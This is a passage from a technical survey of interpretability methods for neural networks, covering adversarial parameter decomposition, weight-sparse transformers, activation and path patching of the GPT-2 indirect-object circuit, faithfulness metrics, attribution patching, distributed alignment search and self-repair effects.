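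A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can be set anywhere from absent to full strength. If the loss measured only how well the outputs matched, the predictor could assign every subcomponent an importance of 1 and remove nothing. The penalty on importance, Σ_c |g_c|^p for some positive p, pushes these values down, so importance should stay high only where removing the subcomponent damages the output. Training still uses gradients, but it now tests importance by actually removing subcomponents.

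Bushnaq and colleagues used SPD to recover the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder toy networks that APD could not practically decompose. But random removal was too lenient a test for language models.

### Removal chosen by an adversary

Testing random combinations of subcomponents can miss the damaging ones. Suppose that 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each shift a logit, 50 of them by +0.1 and 50 by -0.1, so that the shifts cancel when all of them are in place. Scaling each one by a random amount typically moves the logit by about 0.3, but removing only the negative ones moves it by 5. Random sampling would almost never find that combination.

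In adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published in April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the random removals and add a second set chosen to do as much damage as possible. An optimizer adjusts the numbers r_c to increase the difference between the two outputs. It can only reduce subcomponents as far as their importance ratings allow, so any damage it causes means that a rating is wrong or a subcomponent is badly chosen. To save computation, the researchers carry the adversarial values of r_c over from one batch of text to the next and update them three times per batch.

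VPD also corrects a fault in the measure of simplicity. A rank-one piece can contain two unrelated mechanisms if, for example, both write in the same direction:

U V_Aᵀ + U V_Bᵀ = U (V_A + V_B)ᵀ

The right-hand side is still a single rank-one matrix. If the network never uses the two mechanisms at the same time, the importance penalty is the same whether they share one piece or have separate pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of mechanisms sharing a piece in some decompositions, so they added a penalty that grows roughly as n log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of token positions at which the network needs the piece. One piece needed at 500 positions adds about 4,480, while two pieces, each needed at 250 positions, add about 3,990 in total, so separating the mechanisms lowers the penalty.

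Another change in VPD makes the parts sum exactly to W. VPD adds the difference between W and the sum of its subcomponents as an extra part, which it always treats as removable. Otherwise, a small leftover could contribute to the network's computation without appearing in the explanation.

### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on general text and used VPD to decompose its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They left out the embedding matrix, which accounts for more than half of the parameters. The decomposition produced about 10,000 active subcomponents, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position.

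The original model's loss was 2.71. With every subcomponent at full strength, the loss was 2.72, so the parts added up to nearly the right weights. Randomly removing subcomponents raised the loss to 2.84, and keeping only those with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training and 2.94 after about 12%. Roughly 2% of the active subcomponents therefore gave a usable approximation of the model, though with a noticeably higher loss.

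The adversarial results were weaker. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after the adversary had taken 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, by which point the predictions were useless. The model therefore cannot do without some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents, so this decomposition does not strictly meet the third requirement.

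Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In the example with 100 small shifts, an adversary can combine harmless noise into a large effect, even if no single subcomponent does anything important. They therefore made the adversary in these tests use the same removals on every text in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit noise in any one text. They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that a researcher might make, but they do not know how much robustness is needed to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model.

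They also compared VPD with transcoders, which are separate, wider layers trained to imitate MLP layers while keeping few units active. When they replaced all four MLP layers, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under each of three ways of counting the parts. But the comparison gave VPD an advantage, because VPD was trained to reproduce the model's final output, while each transcoder was trained to reproduce the activations of particular layers.

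VPD's advantage disappeared with matching objectives: the best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with about 0.4 for VPD. But those transcoders had trained on clean inputs from the original model. When transcoders of this type received each other's errors instead, they raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both arrangements and when the researchers replaced one layer at a time. This stability is better evidence for VPD than the original comparison, because an accurate copy of a layer should work whatever the other layers do.

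Transcoders also tend to split a general feature into several narrow ones when researchers give them more units. Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of subcomponents available to VPD eightfold, from half the standard number to four times it, and the number that became active stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all their extra units. The any-combination rule probably explains this difference, because narrow copies of one mechanism interfere with each other when the unneeded ones stay on.

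### Attention that several heads share

VPD can describe an attention computation that doesn't belong to a single head. A query subcomponent reads one direction, V_c, from the residual stream and writes a vector that has a separate slice, U_c^h, for each head h. Key subcomponents work in the same way. Apart from an adjustment for the distance between positions, the score that head h gives to position j from position i is

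score_h(i, j) = Σ_c Σ_d (V_c · x_i)(U_c^h · U_d^h)(V_d · x_j)

where c runs over query subcomponents and d over key subcomponents. Each term is the contribution of one pair, and a pair can contribute to several heads at once.

In the model's second layer, one pair of subcomponents, active at nearly every position, increases attention to recent tokens in several heads, including one that would usually be called a "previous-token head" because it gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Removing the query half of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of these heads, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. This ablation is much stronger evidence than the weights that the heads share this computation. The weights alone would have been weak evidence because VPD's attention subcomponents span all the heads in a layer by default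 and nothing in the training confines them to one.

A more specialized query subcomponent in the same layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It pairs with one key subcomponent for "it" and another that responds most strongly to "there", so the verb attends back to these words. Most of this happens in one head, with a smaller contribution from a second. The mechanism is crude, and a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

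### Editing a part by hand

If a subcomponent has one function, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". (Parts of their paper call this an edit of "emotion" predictions, but the experiment concerns emoticons.) A simple rule about the colon would not work, because colons have many other uses. In the third layer, the researchers found several subcomponents that responded to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one and replaced the direction it writes with the direction that raises the logit for "o".

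The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning worked better. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a small low-rank change to the same matrix on 947 examples, and it had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near the emoticons and in other text. A version trained on only 10 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers chose the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it, so the result does not show how often such edits would succeed. This kind of edit needs no labelled examples, but producing the decomposition took 400,000 training steps.

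### Whether the parts belong to the network

A decomposition may reflect its training objective more than the network it describes. VPD's losses reward parts that are small, rarely needed and easy to remove, so training pushes the decomposition toward such parts whether or not the network has any. The importance predictor is also powerful, with roughly 540 million parameters based on its published dimensions, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

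The danger is clearest when researchers use the importance ratings to choose what to keep. In one test, the model gave a probability of 0.547 to completing "< u , v" with a closing ">". When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the second layer's relevant attention outputs from the full model, the probability fell to 0.015. They then removed the same outputs from a pruned explanation of this prediction. With only the parts that the ratings selected, the probability stayed at about 1, as if those outputs did not matter. With adversarial removal, it fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result. Evidently, a set of parts fitted to one prompt can produce the answer without the model's usual computation.

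Bushnaq and colleagues have a partial reply. Every combination of VPD's parts is a possible setting of the original network's weights, whereas a transcoder may compute things that the original layers cannot. The rule about removal excludes lookup tables, and the steady number of active subcomponents suggests that the method isn't creating parts merely to fill the available space.

Different runs of the method agree only partly. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read, 0.48 for those they write, and 0.28 for whole rank-one matrices. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01. Transcoders scored 0.61 to 0.81 with their usual training and 0.35 to 0.44 when trained on the model's final output. The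 researchers suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a subcomponent from a single run is weak evidence of a distinct mechanism, but its measured effects, such as the loss of attention to recent tokens, are still facts about the model.

### Networks with few weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study single trained weights directly instead of learning a decomposition. This rarely works in an ordinary (dense) network, where superposition makes one weight take part in many unrelated computations. They therefore used weight-sparse transformers, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2025. Training forces most of these models' weights to zero, and the remaining weights form small circuits that people can read, but the models keep only some of their ability to predict text.

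To find out when a weight matters, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions as possible descriptions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a function, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the function was true:

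recovery = 1 - (loss with the weight restored there - original loss) / (loss with the weight removed - original loss)

The inverse score uses the same formula but restores the weight only where the function is false. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the function is true leaves a rise of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.00095, the inverse score is 0.05. A good description has high recovery and a low inverse score. The final score is the smaller of recovery and 1 minus the inverse score. Here those are 0.9 and 0.95, so the final score is 0.9.

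A weight passes if its best description scores at least 0.75. The description must also be true at no more than half of all positions, because one that is always true would otherwise get a perfect score. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested random samples of nonzero MLP weights from four models: Gao and colleagues' model, trained on Python code with about 99% of its weights at zero; Drori's model, trained on simple stories with about 98% at zero; a dense version of Drori's model; and Pythia-70M, which is also dense.

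| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most reliable, because many weights have such small effects that a description can pass by luck. This happened more often in the dense models. In Pythia-70M, only 47% of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between weights, compared with 85% to 90% in the sparse models. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models.

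Some descriptions are quite specific. In Gao and colleagues' model, one neuron responds mainly to numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights received separate descriptions, including ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. But most nonzero weights failed the test even in the sparse models. Some of these may have a clear function that the short Python tests could not express, such as tracking whether the text is inside a quotation. Passing the test shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

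It is also unclear how much sparse models can reveal about ordinary ones. Drori's two models have the same architecture, yet far fewer weights passed in the dense one. A network that must work with few weights may learn solutions that an ordinary network never does, so a circuit found in the sparse model could be missing from the dense one. Drori also raised a doubt about the sparse models themselves in the title of a 2026 post, "Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful".

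Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim develop their tests on sparse models, without claiming that sparse and dense models compute in the same way. They hope to use the tests on dense models once researchers have found a better way to divide the weights. Dividing them into VPD's subcomponents is one candidate. A researcher can remove and restore a subcomponent just like a single weight, so recovery and inverse scores would apply to it directly.

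## Replacing activations and watching the output

Researchers can also change an activation while a network processes one input, then compare the output with the normal one. This leaves the weights unchanged, whereas removing a weight changes the network on every input.

The main example here is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads and about 124 million parameters. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how the model continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification.

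### Designing the experiment

An intervention study needs a behaviour, a pair of inputs, a component, a replacement value and a measure of the output. The behaviour should have a clear right answer and a clear wrong one. In this task, the two answers are the two names. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

The paired inputs are a normal ("clean") prompt and an altered ("corrupted") one. They should have the same number of tokens, so that positions correspond. If a researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". Replacing the names with three unrelated ones keeps the grammar intact but leaves no right answer. The choice of pair determines what the experiment can find. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of a model that handle the landmark,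 while pairing it with an Italian translation locates those that handle the language.

The component can be anything from a whole layer to a single neuron. Starting with one layer at a time is safer than patching several together, because joint effects don't simply add up. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched groups of adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and found that the peak effect was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the single-layer effects.

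Wang and colleagues mostly measured the output with the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 in the unaltered model. A head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't affect this measure. Probability is harder to interpret because the same change in logits can have a large or small effect on it. If these two names were the only possible answers, raising the logit difference from -1 to 1 would raise the probability of "Mary" from 27% to 73%, but raising the difference from 4 to 6 would raise the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

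### Choosing the replacement value

Researchers use five main kinds of ablation, and each asks a different question.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | Its average over a reference set of inputs | What happens if it supplies only its usual value? |
| Resample | Its activation on another input | What happens if it responds to the wrong input? |
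| Noise | Its activation after random noise is added to it or to the token embeddings | What happens if its information is blurred? |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How well can the rest of the network do without information from it? |

Different ablation methods can give very different errors. Suppose a component outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 3 on the other half, and the rest of the network squares this number, so the normal outputs are 1 and 9. The average squared error is 41 with zero ablation, 32 with resample ablation, 17 with mean ablation and 16 with optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with about 2.24. All four methods remove all the information the component carries about the input, so the differences in error come from the replacement values.

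Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from ablation into deletion, which is the loss of information, and spoofing, which is the harm from a misleading value. They measured both in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from the older methods therefore came from spoofing. A weakness of optimal ablation is that gradient descent may find a constant that the network never produces.

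Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on a component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead. They calculated the averages on sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over the task's own sentences would still contain the information that one name appears twice. They also averaged within each sentence template to preserve the grammar. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) relies mainly on zero ablation but repeats its main tests with mean ablation as a check.

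Replacing an activation with its value on a matched corrupted prompt hides whatever the two prompts share. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example from a programming task in which both prompts contain the same variable name. The circuit has to copy that name to the last position, but patching between the prompts never changes it, so the copying mechanism goes unnoticed. Mean ablation over many prompts produced more complete circuits, although patching made it easier to get good scores.

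### Activation patching in numbers

Activation patching takes three runs. The researcher runs the network on the clean prompt and saves its activations, runs it on the corrupted prompt, and then runs one of the prompts again with a chosen activation replaced by its value from the other. The usual summary is

normalised effect = (patched - corrupted) / (clean - corrupted)

where each term is the output measure in that run. A value of 1 means that the patched run matches the clean one, and 0 means that it matches the corrupted one.

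Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on clean sentences but replaced the outputs of four heads with their outputs on sentences where the two names had exchanged roles. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to -3.16, so the model now preferred the wrong name. The corrupted sentences are ordinary examples of the same task with the roles reversed, so their average should be about -3.55. This gives

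(-3.16 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 0.39 / 7.10 ≈ 0.05

Changing 4 of the model's 144 heads moved the output about 95% of the way from the clean result to the corrupted one.

Wang and colleagues used other corrupted sentences to identify what information these heads convey. The heads might indicate which name appears twice (a token signal) or where it first appears (a position signal). Replacing the names at random but keeping their positions reduced the logit difference only to 2.45, while reversing the position signal and keeping the token signal reduced it to -0.99. Across all six combinations they tested, the logit difference was approximately 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token, where each signal is 1 if it is original and -1 if reversed, and the token signal is 0 if the names are random. The position signal therefore affects the logit difference more than the token signal does.

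### Restoring an answer and disrupting it

In the experiment on those four heads, Wang and colleagues inserted corrupted activations into a clean run. Researchers call this noising, even when they add no random noise, and it tests whether the original activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising inserts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. When Zhang and Nanda denoised the same four heads, the normalised effect was 1.04, a full recovery.

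The two tests often give different results. In the three-unit network discussed earlier, restoring either of two copies could restore the answer, but removing one did no harm. When a network has to combine two pieces of information, removing either one does harm, but restoring only one does not restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds when both words are present. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising shows that the two word embeddings, the head and the neuron are all necessary. Denoising them one at a time identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head is not enough because the neuron still lacks "Peace", whereas the neuron's clean activation already combines both words. A component that is sufficient in this sense may therefore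 depend on many earlier components.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the effect of patching a component does not bound the effect of ablating it, or vice versa. A patch's effect depends on how much the component's contribution differs between two inputs, while an ablation's effect depends on the size of its contribution on a single input. Suppose the sign of a score decides the answer. On input B, two components each add -0.5, for a total of -1. On input A, each adds 1. Patching either component from A into B gives 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 and reverses the answer, but ablating either one by setting it to zero gives -0.5 and leaves the answer unchanged.

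### Following one path at a time

Changing a head's output affects every later component that uses it. If head A matters to the output, it might act directly or only through a later head B. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these cases. To test the path from one head (the sender) to a chosen receiver, a researcher takes the following steps:

1. Run the network on the clean and corrupted prompts and save the activations.
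2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's corrupted output, keeping every other head at its clean output and letting the MLP layers respond.
3. Save the input that the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the saved one, and let everything after it respond.

Keeping the other heads fixed blocks any route through them. The receiver can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of a head, so the method can show whether one head affects where another attends or what it copies. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalizes the method into a way to state and test claims about which paths matter.

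### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first patching the direct path from each head to the final logits at the last position. Three heads, which they called name mover heads, had large positive effects. These heads attended mainly to the right name, with an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed name vectors through each head's output-value matrix. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lowered the logit of whatever name they attended to.

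Next, the researchers looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and so determine where the name movers attend. They found the four heads from the patching example, called S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John), which reduce attention to the repeated name. They traced the value inputs of these four heads to heads that detect the repetition, and a final round of path patching identified the previous-token heads that the induction heads depend on. The completed circuit has 26 heads. The numbers in the table give the layer and the head within it, both counted from zero.

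| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
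| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Partly replace the name movers after an ablation |

In effect, the circuit finds the names, rules out the repeated one and outputs the other. Unexpectedly, the induction heads help indicate where the repeated name first appeared, rather than predicting the next token. Altering only the position signal from the induction and duplicate-token heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

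Wang and colleagues' account does not explain the MLP layers. The model could still do the task after they ablated any single MLP layer other than the first, but not after they ablated all the MLP layers after the first. Surprisingly, ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated for the loss, an example of self-repair.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

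To check the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it. The average logit difference was 3.56 for the full model and 0.46 lower for the circuit alone, so the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, a measure of its faithfulness.

A faithful circuit can still leave out important parts. If a model contains two identical circuits and either can do the task, one of them is enough for perfect faithfulness. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. For any set of heads K within the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the full model alike, so this number should be small:

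|F(C without K) - F(M without K)|

In the example with two identical circuits, removing the one the researcher found leaves nothing in the explanation, but the model still works. The 26-head circuit passed the test when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. It failed when the researchers searched for the worst K one head at a time, with gaps as large as 3.09, which is most of the original logit difference. The sets that produced these gaps usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

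The remaining criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to contribute. For each head, there must be some set K of other heads such that removing the head along with K makes a clear difference compared with removing K alone. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, a low bar given that the researchers could choose a different K for each head.

A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and the three less distinct duplicate-token and induction heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. But removing whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete. Leaving out the negative heads may have improved its faithfulness, since the missing negative effects could offset missing positive ones.

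If the model avoids repeated names, as the circuit suggests, repeating the correct name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The result supports the account on inputs outside the original templates, though the researchers acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

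### How the choices change the results

The results depend on how a researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise to the second "John" with replacing it by "Mary". On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the token kept this pattern but swapped the names' roles. Noise split the attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, so it disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values had a normalised effect of 0.49 after noise and 1.04 after token replacement. With noise, head 0.10 appeared to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

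Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens rather than adding noise where possible. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers that nearly disappeared when they replaced tokens. But noise doesn't always exaggerate localization, since replacing tokens gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

The result also depends on which token the researcher changes. Changing the second "John" missed most of the three name movers, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every method tested.

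Measuring probability can hide harmful heads, because a probability cannot fall below zero. After token replacement, the average probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for a harmful head meant -0.027 or lower. The negative name mover 11.10 scored -0.022, so they missed it when they measured probability but detected it when they measured logit difference.

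The logit difference can also mislead when a patch damages the model. Suppose the difference is -3.55 in the corrupted run and 3.55 in the clean run. If a patch damages the model until both names are equally likely, the difference is 0 and the normalised effect is 3.55 / 7.10 = 0.5. The patch appears to restore half the behaviour, even though it carries no information about the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the logit of each answer separately.

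Faithfulness scores are just as sensitive to the choice of method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of methods. When they retested the indirect-object circuit, its score moved from the original 87% to above 100% or below 0%, depending on the method. The median score was well over 100% when they ablated individual connections between components at specific token positions, which best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every token position than at specific ones.

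The score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before dividing the circuit's by the full model's, or divide for each prompt and then average. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 85%, but averaging the two percentages gives 288%. On single prompts, Miller and colleagues found some scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model much better on average than on many individual sentences.

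They conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. In a tiny transformer built to compute the proportion of "x" characters so far, one connection carries only token positions. These are the same for every input, so resample ablation changes nothing and the connection appears unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the connection appears essential. Both results are correct, but the ablations test different things. For the indirect-object task, zero ablation tests for the components that make the model output a name at all, while mean ablation leaves much of that processing in place and tests how the model chooses between names.

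Li and Janson found that how well the hand-built circuit scores also depends on the ablation method. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did 29% less damage than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, even circuits smaller than the hand-built one did 84% to 85% less damage than it did. Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, since the hand-built circuit reflects careful analysis. But this argument assumes that the hand-built circuit is good, which is what its score is supposed to test.

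### Estimating patches with gradients

Because the results depend on these choices, researchers should repeat experiments in several ways, but exact patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (clean activation - corrupted activation) · gradient of the output measure

Attribution patching uses the gradient from the corrupted run to estimate the effect of restoring each component, for all components at once. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Edge attribution patching does the same for connections between components.

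The gradient-based estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the output is ReLU(a - 1), and a is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean one. Restoring a to 3 raises the output by 2. The gradient at a = 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Using the gradient at a = 3, which is 1, would give 3. Averaging the gradient from a = 0 to a = 3 gives 2/3, so the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is correct. Methods that integrate gradients use this idea but require more computation.

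*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists such mismatches among the known failures, along with effects that cancel, and proposes a correction that accounts for curvature. Another remedy is to measure a few patches exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the remaining ones. In *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, edge attribution patching did not produce reasonably faithful circuits, so the researchers returned to exact patching. Gradients help narrow a search, but a researcher should use exact patches to confirm the components they identify.

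### Learning which directions to swap

The methods so far require a researcher to decide in advance which component to test. But the information may be spread over several neurons, each of which also does other things. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search for such cases in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm with intermediate variables, and the method looks for directions in activation space that behave like those variables.

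Their smallest example is a network that outputs "true" only if its inputs x1 and x2 are both 1. It has two neurons, h1 and h2, and outputs "true" if h1 + h2 - 1.8 is positive. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both inputs. For the input (0, 1), h1 is -0.34 and h2 is 0.94. For (1, 1), h1 is 0.60 and h2 is 1.28.

Copying h1 from the second input into the first doesn't make the network behave as if both inputs were 1, as it would if h1 represented x1. The total is 0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26, so the answer is still "false". Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees makes the coordinates x1 and x2, which shows that the information about x1 is spread across both neurons. Swapping the first of these coordinates and then undoing the rotation gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28, a total of 0.08 and the right answer, "true".

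In a larger network, nobody knows the rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search learns it by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. It swaps part of the rotated activations between two inputs, rotates them back, and compares the network's output with what the proposed algorithm would output after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match. In the original method, the researcher chooses how many dimensions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns this number, and applies it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) sums up the method as activation patching in transformed coordinates.

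Geiger and colleagues tested a small three-layer network that decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both "true". They proposed that the network first checks whether the objects in each pair are equal. In the first layer, the learned rotation reached 100% accuracy, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 60%. These figures may be somewhat high because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the examples used to learn the rotation.

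A perfect score can also be consistent with more than one description of what a network computes. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base (about 110 million parameters) to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. They found directions that seemed to represent whether one word implies the other (as "dog" implies "mammal"), again with 100% accuracy. But they could split these directions almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words, so the model may have stored both words in those directions without yet working out the relation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports the same ambiguity in its logic-gate networks.

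The search can also raise accuracy in a network that has not learned the task. Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained random networks that did the equality task no better than chance. Accuracy did not improve in small networks, but it rose when the hidden layer was far wider than the input, because the search could find useful directions among many random ones. A high score in a wide layer is therefore more convincing if the same search fails on a random network of that size.

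### What a successful patch supports

If restoring one head's clean activation brings back the answer on nearly every pair of prompts, the head's output contains information about the difference between the prompts, and later layers can use it to produce the answer. This holds for the prompts tested and for the network in the state the corrupted prompt created.

If patching a head changes the output, the head may only have passed the information on rather than worked it out. The model may also have other routes to the same answer. Patching between two prompts can't reveal mechanisms that work the same way on both. For example, if one prompt names Angela Merkel and the other Joe Biden, patching can find what determines "Germany" or "America", but not what makes the model name a country at all. The patched combination of activations may also be off-distribution.

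*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new prompts. Patching unrelated activations should have no such effect. For the S-inhibition heads, the evidence in both directions is strong on the sentences tested. There is weaker evidence that the 26 heads are the complete mechanism, because the circuit failed the hardest completeness test and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. The claim also covers only one model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of them did not attend to either name.

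## When an intervention gives a misleading answer

When the name mover heads in GPT-2 small are ablated, backup heads make up for most of the lost performance, so a researcher who ran only that experiment could conclude that the name mover heads hardly matter. This self-repair is one of several ways a correctly run intervention can lead to a wrong conclusion.

### Later layers that compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts whose completion is a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is the amount the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's most likely token. The total effect is the change in that logit when the researcher ablates the layer and recomputes all later layers.

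For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than its direct effect suggested. It should do at least as much, because ablation removes the layer's contribution and may also disrupt later layers that use it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add more to the answer than usual. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

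Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, compensated by lowering it less once an attention layer had stopped raising it. For ablations in the middle layers, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers supplied more of the response after early ablations, while the MLPs supplied nearly all of it after an ablation at layer 23.

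An ablation effect of zero is hard to interpret because later layers may either cancel a component's output or replace it when it is missing. Suppose the component outputs x, which normally equals some value u, and the network's output is y = x + f, where f comes from later layers. If the later layers cancel x, then f = -x and y is always 0. If they supply u only when x is missing, then y is always u. Ablating the component changes nothing in either case, even though it has no influence on y in the first and normally provides all of y in the second.

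The direct effect can't replace ablation, however. In McGrath and colleagues' model, the early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they act through later layers.

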